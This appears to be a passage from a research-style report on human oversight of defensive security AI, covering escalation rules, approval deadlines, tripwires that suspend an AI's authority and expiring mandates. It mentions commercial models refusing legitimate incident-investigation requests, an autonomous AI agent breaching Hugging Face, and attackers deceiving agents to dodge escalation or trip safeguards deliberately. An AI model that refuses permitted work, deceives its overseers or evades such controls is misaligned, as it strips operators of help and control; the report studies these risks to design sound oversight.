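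Neither CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis nor Cloudflare's reports give the length of their release stages, so an outsider can't calculate how many customers were attacked while waiting for an update. In November, Cloudflare called rapid release of the bot file critical, but a month later it wrote that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary". It also judged that falling back to default settings in November would at worst have meant losing some real-time fine-tuning of bot detection. That suggests brief delays would do only modest harm in that system, though this is the company's opinion and not a measurement.

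There is less evidence about AI agents that make such changes themselves. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that run networks and other IT systems. It finds fairly strong evidence that agents can gather information and diagnose faults, but much less about agents that change settings or act within limits. It proposes that each level of autonomy should carry a budget for how much an agent may do and duties to release changes in stages and reverse them.

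Operators sometimes need to act faster than a staged release allows. Cloudflare's "break glass" procedures give selected staff extra access during a serious incident. In both 2025 outages, the company's own security systems kept people from the tools they needed, so it has since built backup logins for 18 key services. These procedures help staff make urgent repairs, but Cloudflare doesn't specify which protective updates, if any, may still skip the stages.

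A customer under attack could ask to join the first group, which would protect it sooner without exposing everyone else to an untested update. If an attack threatens all customers at once, the operator could shorten the stages but still begin with a small group. In the example, a ten-minute first stage adds so little delay that the company would need a very good record of faultless updates to justify skipping it.

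## Referring decisions to a human supervisor

Rate limits and staged release help people stop a mistake that the software has already begun to make. Escalation refers the decision to a person before the software acts. Suppose the software concludes at 02:10 on a Sunday that a company's order server is probably infected. The company requires approval before isolating that server, so the software sends a request to the analyst on call. She may be asleep, so managers need to decide in advance what the software should do if she doesn't answer.

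### What prompts a request

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) sorts a security agent's actions into three tiers. The agent can look things up and summarise alerts without approval. An analyst must countersign reversible containment and other medium-impact actions. If an action is severe, hard to reverse or likely to affect customers, a named person must approve it and record a reason. Isolating the order server falls into the strictest tier because customers would notice, even though reconnecting it is easy.

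This design refers more decisions to a person than some others do. *SENTINEL-RL* and Ghanem both let software carry out reversible containment without asking. Referring more decisions prevents more mistakes, but it also adds delay and interrupts the analyst more often.

The agent chooses the tier based on the type of action, the severity of the finding, its own confidence and how easily people could reverse the action. An attacker who misleads the agent about any of these can therefore keep the request from reaching a person. As with the action envelope, the check belongs outside the AI system. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, makes the same case and cites a 2025 intrusion in which attackers persuaded a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. A fixed rule that every action on the order server needs approval would still apply if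 the agent were deceived.

A fixed rule for referral also covers mistakes the software makes with high confidence. If the software refers only low-confidence decisions to the supervisor, it won't refer a case where a bulk migration looks exactly like ransomware.

Oktenli adds that a series of steps can do harm even when each step looks permissible. Approving the steps one at a time hides this from the analyst and takes longer. If she needs 20 minutes per request, 30 requests about one intrusion would take her ten hours. It makes more sense for the software to refer the whole plan in one request.

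### What the supervisor sees

An approval is only useful if the analyst knows what she is approving. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026), a design for protecting industrial equipment, requires every action to have a defined target, side effects, maximum duration and way to reverse it. Increasing the logging on one named gateway for 30 minutes meets this requirement, but "block suspicious traffic" does not, because it doesn't specify which traffic or for how long.

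The design would also show the operator the main reasons for the recommendation, the importance of the equipment, and the expected benefit and cost. A request to cut all of the order server's connections for 30 minutes might list the suspicious file activity as evidence and include an estimate of the orders the company would lose. It should also show what the software couldn't check, such as whether anyone had scheduled maintenance, which the analyst can often find out with one phone call.

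However, the analyst may not have the authority to decide. Bilal and colleagues point out that different teams may control different tools and policies, so an organisation needs a written list of who can approve what. Without one, she could spend most of the decision window looking for the person who owns the order server.

*SENTINEL-RL* holds its most serious commands until an analyst approves them by clicking a button. It stores the evidence, the software's confidence and the analyst's sign-off in a log that nobody can alter. Risk officers who reviewed the system valued this log more than anything else in it. The log can prove that the analyst approved a command, but it doesn't show how carefully she considered the evidence or whether she read it at all.

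### If nobody answers

A request needs a deadline and a default, which is what the software does when the deadline passes. There are three main choices.

| Default | If the attack is real | If the alarm is false | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act: carry out the action | Containment comes late | The server goes offline until somebody notices | Stage a convincing false alarm at night |
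| Hold: keep the request open | The attack continues until somebody answers | The server keeps working | Attack when nobody is awake |
| Abort: cancel the request | The attack continues until the software or a person raises it again | The server keeps working | Keep the supervisor busy past the deadline |

Holding a request and aborting it have different results when the answer is late. If the analyst wakes at 05:00 and approves the 02:10 request, a system that held the request will isolate the server on evidence that is almost three hours old. A system that aborted it will need a new request, which takes longer but makes the system check the evidence again.

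Oktenli proposes that, for high-stakes military actions, the system hold for a limited time and then abort if authorisation hasn't arrived. He wants to close what he calls the authority gap, where a system acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can intervene, so nobody with authority made the decision. He would still let the system take low-stakes, reversible actions alone. He does not test the proposal.

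Aborting when the supervisor doesn't respond suits actions that would do irreversible harm. In Oktenli's example, a drone is about to strike a target near protected civilian infrastructure, and the strike can usually be delayed. The closest equivalent in cyber defence is wiping a disk. But inaction can be irreversible too, because if the software aborts an attempt to contain ransomware, the ransomware keeps encrypting files. An attacker who knows that containment is cancelled without a response also has a good reason to attack when the supervisor is unlikely to answer, such as at 3 a.m.

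The better default therefore depends on which error would be worse. The software can act on an office laptop when nobody answers, because a mistake would do little harm. It should abort if the action is wiping a disk. The choice is harder for the order server, because wrongly isolating it and leaving an attack uncontained would both do serious damage. A company could have the software take a milder step while it waits, such as blocking the server's connections to other internal machines but letting customers' orders through. Microsoft built a similar partial containment for domain controllers. Blocking those connections would slow the spread of an attack, but it wouldn't stop the ransomware from encrypting the order server itself.

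### What the wait costs

Suppose approvals take 20 minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and a few are very long. Then:

> Share of approvals that arrive in time = 1 − e^(−decision window ÷ average approval time)

About 78% arrive in time with a 30-minute window, compared with 22% with a five-minute window. A company could use the share that arrives in time as a first estimate of the intervention probability in Kang and colleagues' accountability score.

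Requiring a second approval lowers the share considerably. If two people must approve and the software asks both at once, about 60% of requests get both answers within 30 minutes. If the software asks the second person only after the first has agreed, the share falls to 44%. (Both figures assume that the two people respond independently.)

It may seem sensible to wait a few minutes for the analyst and then act without her. Whether it helps can be checked with the worked example from earlier, in which each of two monthly attacks costs $5,000 a minute and a careful analyst stops nine of ten wrong isolations. If p is the share of requests that she answers before the deadline, the order server costs the company:

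> Monthly cost = $300,000 + $200,000 × p − $270,000 × p

The first figure is the cost of ten mistakes when the software acts alone, the second is the cost of delay, and the third is what the analyst saves by stopping mistakes. Each additional request she answers saves more than it costs, so the company should give her as long as she needs. A five-minute deadline would cost about $284,500 a month, compared with $230,000 with no deadline. For laptops, where a mistake costs $2,000, each answer costs more than it saves, so the software should act at once. Under these assumptions, a deadline between acting at once and waiting indefinitely is never the cheapest choice.

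This result comes from assuming that response times follow an exponential distribution, which makes an analyst who has been silent for an hour as likely to answer in the next minute as one who has just received the request. In practice, an analyst who has been silent for 15 minutes is probably asleep or busy, so waiting longer helps little and a deadline makes sense at that point. Companies can find the right deadline by checking their own records for how often an answer came after 5, 15 or 30 minutes of silence.

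### How fast attackers moved in the 2026 reports

Security companies measure attack speeds from the incidents they investigate, but most of them also sell faster response, so they benefit from alarming figures. The usual measure is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, and ReliaQuest (2026) reports 34.

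Other reports time different stages of an attack. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) measures the time from first access to data theft. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) measures how soon intruders target Active Directory, Microsoft's central record of accounts and permissions. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) covers Elastic's research on password-stealing programs, which is based on only 27 cases.

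The last column of the table applies the formula, with an average approval time of 20 minutes.

| Source of the figure | What the company sells | What it timed | Time | Approvals in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Software that protects devices | Average breakout | 29 minutes | 77% |
| CrowdStrike | | Fastest breakout | 27 seconds | 2% |
| ReliaQuest | Automated security operations | Average breakout | 34 minutes | 82% |
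| ReliaQuest | | Fastest breakout | 4 minutes | 18% |
| ReliaQuest | | Fastest data theft | 6 minutes | 26% |
| Elastic, in Help Net Security | Security software | Average time from infection to a login with stolen credentials | 8 minutes | 33% |
| Palo Alto Networks | SOC automation | First access to data theft, in the fastest cases | 72 minutes | 97% |
| Sophos | Managed detection and response | Median time from first access to an attempt on Active Directory | 3.4 hours | Over 99% |

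The fastest cases shouldn't set the referral rule for every case. Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA y pueden requerir solo 27 segundos* (2026) describes the 27-second breakout as exceptional and notes that CrowdStrike did not attribute it to AI. CrowdStrike's average breakout time covers only incidents in which it saw an intruder move to another machine, so it leaves out intruders whom defenders stopped before that.

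Even so, the last column is too optimistic, partly because the window opens when the intruder arrives, while the analyst's response time is counted only from when the software sends its request. If detection takes ten minutes, a 29-minute window shrinks to 19 minutes, and the share of approvals that arrive in time falls from 77% to 61%.

Averages also obscure how quickly some attacks break out. If breakout and approval times both follow exponential distributions, the chance that approval comes first is 29 ÷ (29 + 20), or 59%, even with instant detection.

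The time of day matters more than either. Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. Much of that share would be expected by chance, because 70% of the week falls outside 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. But in a broader set of 321 attacks, 37% began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., more than twice the share expected by chance. Suppose an analyst takes 20 minutes on average to answer during office hours and two hours at other times. If 88% of attacks come at those other times, only 28% of approvals arrive within 29 minutes. A company that measured approval times only during office hours would expect 77%.

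Other figures suggest that approval is often a small part of the delay. The incident-response company Mandiant reports in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. Sophos reports a median of three days for its own customers, which are mostly smaller. In the Sophos cases, data theft typically took place about two hours before detection, so removing every approval step would not have prevented it.

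One criminal group often breaks in and then hands its access to another, which deploys ransomware. Kutscher also reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools for it. Kutscher therefore advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as signs of a second, more serious intrusion. A low severity score is thus a poor reason for an escalation system to leave an alert until morning.

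### Measured response times

No published measurement seems to compare containment times for the same software with and without an approval step. The closest is ReliaQuest's claim that organisations using AI and automation contain threats in 4 minutes, compared with 16 hours for manual work.

The 16-hour figure is weak because ReliaQuest's announcement describes it as "up to" 16 hours in one place and as an average in another. A year earlier, ReliaQuest put containment without automation at 6.3 hours and the best automated result at three minutes. People probably didn't become two and a half times slower in a year, so the definition or the mix of customers may have changed. The manual time also includes investigating the alert and choosing a response, which software can do before it asks an analyst to approve, so comparing manual and automated times can't show how much time the analyst's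 approval would add.

Cyberbit (2026), which sells training exercises, measured security teams during simulated attacks. The median team took 62 minutes to detect an attack and another 71 minutes to make its first response. If response times after detection follow an exponential distribution with that 71-minute median, only about a quarter of responses would begin within 29 minutes. The 71 minutes include investigation, as ReliaQuest's figure does, so an analyst who receives a finished proposal should respond faster.

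#### The response at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share machine-learning models and data. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the company was already using a language model to sort its security alerts, and connections between those alerts exposed the intrusion. The company then blocked the routes the agent had used to run code, removed it from the affected machines, rebuilt some of them and began replacing stolen credentials.

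Software detected the attack on Hugging Face, and the security team ended it. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the attacker's first recorded action was at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July. The last was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut the attacker's network access. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) estimates that the attacker spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure.

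These figures count time from the attacker's actions rather than from the first alert, so they don't measure how long anyone took to respond. Hugging Face has since started forwarding the most serious signals to its responders within minutes, which suggests that the referral had been too slow. The intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend, when a slow referral is most likely.

Commercial language models also refused some of the company's requests for help with the investigation because the evidence contained real attack commands, so staff used a model they could run themselves. It reconstructed the attack and identified the affected credentials from a log of more than 17,000 events. An analyst who relies on a similar tool to explain an urgent request should check beforehand that it will accept evidence containing attack commands.

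### Whether supervisors catch mistakes

The worked example assumed that the analyst stops nine out of ten wrong isolations. Requiring her approval to isolate the order server covers its cost only if she stops at least two-thirds of them, because the delay costs $200,000 a month and the wrong isolations would otherwise cost $300,000. Her catch rate therefore matters as much as her speed in deciding whether to require approval.

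Human supervisors are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Ghanem cites the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, who found this problem in experts as well as beginners and reported that training and instructions did little to prevent it. People stopped checking when the automation was nearly always right, and became more vigilant when its reliability varied. Supervisors may therefore check a more accurate defensive AI less carefully, making its few remaining mistakes more likely to get through.

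Involving a person can even increase confidence in bad work. In another experiment that Ghanem cites, by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure programs than people without one, but were more likely to believe their programs were secure. The participants wrote code with the assistant, so the result may not apply to analysts who only approve or reject an AI's proposals.

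Direct evidence from defensive AI is scarce. Bilal and colleagues reviewed research on AI agents that run networks and found no study mainly devoted to how people work with an operational agent over a long period. Operators may also trust an agent too little, and an analyst who vetoes correct containments does as much damage as one who approves them too slowly. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes operators' distrust of AI agents whose reasoning they can't follow.

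Checking a conclusion is often much quicker than working it out, so a human reviewer can be useful without redoing the machine's work. The analyst can find out whether someone is migrating the order server tonight without reconstructing the software's whole case. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief overlooks this difference when it argues that there is little point in having a reviewer unless she redoes the work, which would remove much of the benefit of using the machine. Her review adds the most when she can consult something the software can't see, and very little when she only looks at the same evidence.

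One way to reduce automation bias is to have the analyst record her own judgement before she sees the software's. Ghanem cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design made people rely less on the machine's answer. It also slows the decision, so it suits a request with a 30-minute window better than one with a five-minute window. Ghanem also predicts that reviewers who see the machine's verdict first will miss more of the errors that the machine misses, but nobody has yet tested this for security decisions.

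Managers can also check whether the analyst is really reviewing proposals before she approves them. Ghanem suggests comparing how often she overrides the software with how often the software is wrong. If 2% of its proposals are wrong and she approves 200 in a row, there is less than a 2% chance that all of them were right. The company can also plant false proposals and count how many she catches, as long as a separate program keeps the planted ones from taking effect if she approves them.

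### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence has a longer record of people supervising fast machines, which provides a precedent for defensive AI but does not test it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen.

The Patriot system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, because it flew like one and the battery received no reply to its identification signal. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. So a supervisor can sometimes prevent a mistake by waiting, although waiting would have been fatal if the missile had been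 real.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. That arrangement suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot batteries, so even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to produce an error. A SOC faces the same problem when harmless events vastly outnumber attacks. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this.

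John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, doubted that giving crews more formal control would be enough. He still argued in 2017, 14 years after the shootdowns, that crews had practised routine drills but lacked the expertise to recognise when the system was wrong. An approval button lets an analyst refuse an action, but an analyst who has never seen a false alarm that looks like ransomware has little basis for deciding when to refuse.

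US Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Oktenli). The January 2023 edition exempts some supervised weapons from the senior review that it requires for other autonomous weapons. The exemption covers weapons that defend a staffed base, ship or vehicle against very fast or numerous attacks, provided that they target objects and not people. Operators must be able to intervene and stop these weapons before the damage becomes unacceptable.

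The 2023 edition also requires a weapon to stop, or ask an operator before continuing, if it can't complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. Oktenli objects that policy of this kind states a requirement without supplying a mechanism to enforce it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they didn't discover the mistake in the minute they had.

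### Auditing a sample instead of approving everything

Supervisors who have too little time for each decision might do better to make fewer decisions. Ghanem hypothesizes that, when there are many actions and the machine's error rate stays the same, people will catch more errors by auditing a sample afterwards than by approving every action beforehand. He says this would be refuted if people approving actions still caught the same share of errors as the volume rose. Elsewhere in the paper, he states the hypothesis as a fact. He bases it on research on automation bias, and no study appears to have tested it directly in a SOC.

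Auditing a random sample of the software's actions leaves an analyst more time for each one than approving them all. If the software takes 1,000 actions during an eight-hour shift, she has about 29 seconds to approve each. If she audits 100 of them instead, she has almost five minutes for each, which may be enough to look at the affected machine's history or call its user.

But an auditor can't catch errors in actions she doesn't sample. If she samples 10% of actions and finds 90% of the errors in them, she catches only 9% of all errors. Someone who spends 29 seconds approving each action would have to be very inattentive to catch fewer. If the hypothesis is about individual errors, it probably fails at this sampling rate unless automation bias is severe.

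The audit does much better with errors that share a cause. Suppose a faulty rule makes the software wrongly isolate 20 laptops that run the same payroll program. The auditor has a 9% chance of catching each error, so her chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. Catching one is enough for her to find the rule and release all 20 laptops. A person approving the same isolations might also notice the pattern, but would have little time to look for it.

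An audit also comes after the action, so it can limit the harm from a mistake but not prevent the mistake. Twenty employees would still be without laptops until the auditor reached one of their cases or they complained. For laptops, that may well be acceptable in exchange for immediate containment. It is less acceptable for the order server. Approval is unworkable for laptops because there are too many requests, but requests to isolate the server would be rare, so an analyst would have time to consider each one properly.

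A SOC could test Ghanem's hypothesis with two groups of its own analysts, one approving every action the software proposes and the other auditing a sample. Both groups would have the same working time and the same known mistakes planted among the proposals. By raising the number of proposals from a few dozen to a thousand per shift, the SOC could find the volume at which auditing becomes better, if there is one. It should count repeated and isolated errors separately, and record how long each mistake would have lasted before somebody reversed it.

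## Tripwires that suspend the machine's authority

A tripwire suspends or reduces the software's authority as soon as a preset condition occurs, even if no analyst has noticed a problem. An analyst who audits a sample of the software's actions finds a faulty rule only when she reaches one of the mistakes it caused, and at night nobody may be auditing.

Suppose a large company's defensive AI isolates about two devices in an ordinary hour. A simple tripwire for it would have five parts.

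| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Signal | The number of devices the software has isolated in the past hour |
| Threshold | Eight devices |
| Change of authority | The software may no longer isolate a device without approval |
| Safe state | Existing isolations stay in place, and new proposals go to an analyst |
| Restart rule | The analyst on call restores the authority after checking the eight devices |

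A rate limit of eight an hour, by contrast, would let a faulty program isolate eight more devices every hour until morning.

Security staff also use "tripwire" to mean a decoy, such as a fake administrator account or a file named "passwords" that no employee has reason to open. A decoy reveals an attacker but doesn't suspend the software's authority. It produces few false positives because hardly anyone touches it innocently, so an alert from one is a good reason for the software to act. A backup program or a security scan may still set it off unless staff exempt them.

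### Choosing a signal

A burst of device isolations is the quickest sign that a bad rule has started treating healthy devices as infected. A single action can also trigger suspension if it targets the order server or the last working administrator account. Lost logging is a reason to suspend the software because staff can't reliably reverse actions they have no record of.

A rise in the share of actions that staff reverse can reveal a gradual loss of accuracy, but it takes longer to detect. If staff normally reverse one isolation a day and the error rate triples, they will reverse about three. Even at the normal rate, three or more reversals will occur by chance on about one day in 12, so the company would need several days of records to be confident that the error rate had risen. The count may also stay low at weekends because nobody is there to reverse actions.

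A burst of isolations can also mean that the software is responding correctly to a real attack. If an infection doubles every five minutes, it reaches eight devices in 15 minutes, and isolating the eighth would suspend the defence mid-attack. The company could let the software keep its authority if a separate detector confirms the infections or somebody has touched a decoy. But an attacker who wants the software to lock out the company's own staff, as in Enriquez's experiment, could then touch a decoy to keep the software running.

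### Keeping the tripwire separate from the model

The tripwire shouldn't rely on the model's reports about its own actions, because the fault that makes the model isolate healthy devices may also affect those reports. The winner of the AI Cyber Challenge still signalled that it was running while it failed on a whole group of tasks. It is safer for ordinary code on another machine to count isolations from the firewall's records. That code needs permission to revoke the account the model uses to issue commands, and the model must not be able to change the threshold or reset the count.

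A separate mechanism can still fail, as Cloudflare's kill switch did in December 2025. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) nevertheless strongly favours kill switches, because operators can't predict every way a system will misbehave and need several means of changing it while it runs. This is also a good argument for having more than one kill switch. Kang and colleagues require at least two independent channels for putting an agent into its halt state and warn that halting must not open new routes for an attacker.

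### Setting the threshold

Suppose a tripwire checks its signal every hour and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time. It will trip by mistake about nine times a year (8,760 × 0.001). If a person restarts the software within 30 minutes each time, the company has no automated defence for at most about 4.4 hours a year. If two attacks a month come at random times, one would begin during those gaps no more than about once in 80 years.

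The gaps are much longer if the company has nobody on duty outside 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. A false trip at night or at the weekend then has to wait until the next working morning, so the same nine trips leave the company without automated defence for about 125 hours a year. An attack would begin during a gap about once every three years, or more often if attackers prefer nights and weekends.

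A looser threshold causes fewer false trips but lets more mistakes through. The table assumes that the software normally isolates two devices an hour, independently of one another, and that restarts take 30 minutes. The last column shows what happens if a slow fault adds three wrong isolations an hour and nobody notices it before the wire trips.

| Isolations in an hour that trip the wire | False trips a year | Hours without automated defence | Average wrong isolations before the slow fault trips it |
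|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40 | 20 | 13 |
| 8 | 10 | 4.8 | 22 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 44 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 94 |

Raising the threshold from eight to ten allows 72 more wrong isolations each time such a fault occurs, which would cost $144,000 at the earlier price of $2,000 per laptop. It also avoids about 4.6 hours a year without automated defence, but this saves only about $950 a year if attacks cost $5,000 a minute. A threshold of eight is therefore better unless such faults are extremely rare. If nobody is available to restart the software at night, ten could easily be better.

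The company can also add a second tripwire with a longer window. If 80 isolations within 24 hours suspend the software, the slow fault lasts about 11 hours and causes about 32 wrong isolations, even with the hourly threshold at ten. The second tripwire adds very few false trips under the table's assumptions. In practice, isolations cluster because one attack often affects several machines, so a company should calculate its thresholds from its own records.

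### Three safe states

After a tripwire is triggered, the software could stop acting and lift every block it has imposed, keep the existing blocks but add none, or fall back to fixed rules. A fixed rule might isolate any device that starts encrypting hundreds of files a minute, regardless of the model's output.

The table compares these choices 30 minutes after the trip. In the first case, a faulty rule has isolated eight healthy devices. In the second, an attack has infected nine devices, the software has isolated eight, and the infection spreads from any device still connected, doubling every five minutes.

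| Safe state | After a fault | After a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lift every block | All eight devices are back online | 576 infected devices |
| Keep blocks, add none | Eight devices are still offline | 64 infected devices, plus the eight in isolation |
| Fixed rules | Eight devices are still offline, and the rules may add others | Between 1 and 64 infected devices, plus those in isolation |

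Lifting every block is hard to justify for laptops, because it saves eight people half an hour and risks losing the network. Keeping the existing blocks is a reasonable default if somebody can restart the software quickly. Fixed rules are more useful when nobody can, as long as they don't depend on the data that misled the model. They will miss attacks that the model would have recognised, so the defence will still be less effective.

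### Attackers who trip the wire on purpose

The estimate of one unlucky attack in 80 years assumes that attacks and false trips coincide only by chance. An attacker who knows about the tripwire can trigger it deliberately. Suppose an intruder secretly controls 30 laptops and runs obvious malware on eight of them. The software isolates those eight and loses its authority, so the intruder can use the other 22 without facing any automatic defence until somebody restarts it.

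The safe state determines how much the intruder gains. If the software lifts every block, the intruder also gets the eight laptops back. If it keeps its blocks, the intruder has lost those laptops but can still spread from the others. If it falls back to fixed rules, the intruder faces a weaker defence that may be easier to study in advance.

Enriquez's experiment shows why a company might accept this risk. A tripwire set at five disabled accounts would have prevented 13 of the 18 lockouts, though it would also have left the attacker with those 13 accounts.

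A company could suspend authority only for the office or group of machines where a burst of activity triggered the tripwire, keeping the rest of the network defended. An intruder could still choose which group to expose, but could not switch off all the defenses at once. If lost logging also triggers a suspension, an intruder may only need to disrupt the log server, so each device should store its own records for a few minutes to let the software keep working through a short interruption. It also makes sense to treat every suspension as a possible attack and alert someone immediately, even at night.

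The company can test each safe state by giving its own security testers control of a few dozen machines and asking them to trigger the tripwire. It should check not only that the software stops but also how far the testers spread before it restarts, because the main danger is an attacker spreading while the software is stopped.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Automatic halts have been used in financial markets for decades and are a precedent for defensive AI, though not a test of it. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had a signal and a threshold but nothing that automatically changed its trading system's authority. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what happened.

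Knight had installed new code in the system that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. On that server, orders marked for the new code activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that no longer stopped when an order was complete. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into some four million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million after buying about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and selling about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back.

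Knight's unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop the orders. Staff had to spot the breach on a monitoring tool that didn't display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the positions had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic stop set that low might have tripped on ordinary days too, but even one set at $200 million would have taken effect within about 80 seconds. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

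Other warnings also depended on people. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails referring to the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers activate the old function as well. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

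Microsoft also relies on people to watch automatic attack disruption. Its overview describes round-the-clock monitoring for anomalous behaviour and experts who review the feature's actions. It mentions no preset condition that would suspend the feature automatically, though one may exist.

Knight could have disconnected its system and lost some business, with no opponent waiting for it to disconnect. A company that suspends its defence during an attack may lose far more, so Knight's case supports an automatic stop more strongly for a trading system than for a defensive one.

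### The trading halts of March 2020

US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Neither 15-minute halt applies after 3:25 p.m. The index crossed the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020 as fear of the pandemic spread, once within a second of the market's opening.

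The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market. The group consisted of the exchanges, the brokers' self-regulator and advisers from large financial firms, so it was partly judging its own system. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly. CME, the main futures exchange, heard the news on a conference call and halted related contracts by hand. That took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts traded.

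A fixed threshold can become outdated, as happened with the stock market's trading halts. The first rule, in 1988, halted trading if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, which was then about 12%. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the threshold to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that a fall of only 4.5% triggered a halt. SEC staff judged the threshold much too low. The exchanges now use percentages and recalculate the levels every day.

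The company's tripwire has the same weakness. If the company doubles in size and the software then normally isolates four devices an hour, a threshold of eight will cause about 450 false trips a year instead of ten.

#### Whether traders rush to beat the halt

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts and so help cause it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model to show that prices should become much more volatile near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. They report that market data support the model's predictions. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that halts on 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to stabilise a market dominated by individual investors.

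The evidence from March 2020 is more favourable. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more volatility and wider gaps between buying and selling prices immediately after trading resumed, but concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market overall. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, although the New York Stock Exchange reported that they then stayed near it for most of the day on three of the four days. The Golub Center also noted that it is hard to know what would have happened without the halts.

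The MWCB Working Group found no support for a magnet effect at 7% or 13%, and lacked the data to draw a conclusion about 20%. It reasoned partly that the index kept falling after the 7% halts, so the threshold wasn't holding it in place. That is weak evidence, because the magnet effect concerns how quickly prices approach a threshold, not where they settle afterwards.

The choice of signal that triggers a suspension may matter. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a model in which halting trading when volatility is high, rather than at a given price, reduces the side effects.

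None of these studies involves an opponent who benefits from the halt itself. During a trading halt, a trader can't sell, but neither can anyone else, and they all get time to think. Suspending a defensive AI stops only the defender, so an attacker has a much stronger reason than a frightened trader to push the signal over its threshold. We can therefore infer little about what attackers would do from evidence that traders held back in 2020.

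### Restarting like a power line

Electricity companies have long used a restart rule that doesn't always need a person. A recloser is a switch that cuts the current in an overhead power line when it detects a fault. Many faults are brief, such as when a branch touches the wire and falls away, so the recloser waits a moment and reconnects the line. If the fault is still there, it disconnects again. After a set number of attempts, often three, it locks out, and the line stays dead until a person resets the recloser.

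A defensive AI could follow the same rule. If it restarted automatically two minutes after each trip, the nine false trips a year would leave the company without automated defence for about 18 minutes instead of 4.4 hours. A false trip on a Saturday night would no longer last until Monday. But automatic restarts would also give a lasting fault more chances to do damage. With a threshold of eight isolations and three retries, the software could wrongly isolate 32 devices before it locked out.

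The recloser is again a precedent rather than a test of defensive AI. Unlike a branch on a power line, an attacker can learn the software's schedule and act during the gaps. In a two-minute gap, an infection that doubles every five minutes grows by about a third, which may be tolerable, but one that doubles every minute quadruples. An attacker willing to sacrifice 32 machines could also set off the tripwire four times and force a lockout.

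Electricity companies sometimes turn off automatic reclosing in dry, windy weather, because sending current through a fallen wire can start a fire. Similarly, a company could let the software regain its authority over office laptops automatically but require a person to restore its authority over the order server.

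## Authority that expires unless people renew it

An expiry date ends the software's authority unless a person or a preset rule renews it, even if nothing has gone wrong. A tripwire suspends that authority only when something goes wrong in a way that somebody anticipated. A company can put a time limit on a single action, on a credential (the password or token that lets the software send commands to other machines), or on the mandate (the permission to act without approval).

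| What expires | Example | What happens at expiry | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action | A block on a laptop lasts an hour | The laptop reconnects | Any attacker still on the laptop, and the software's authority to block it again |
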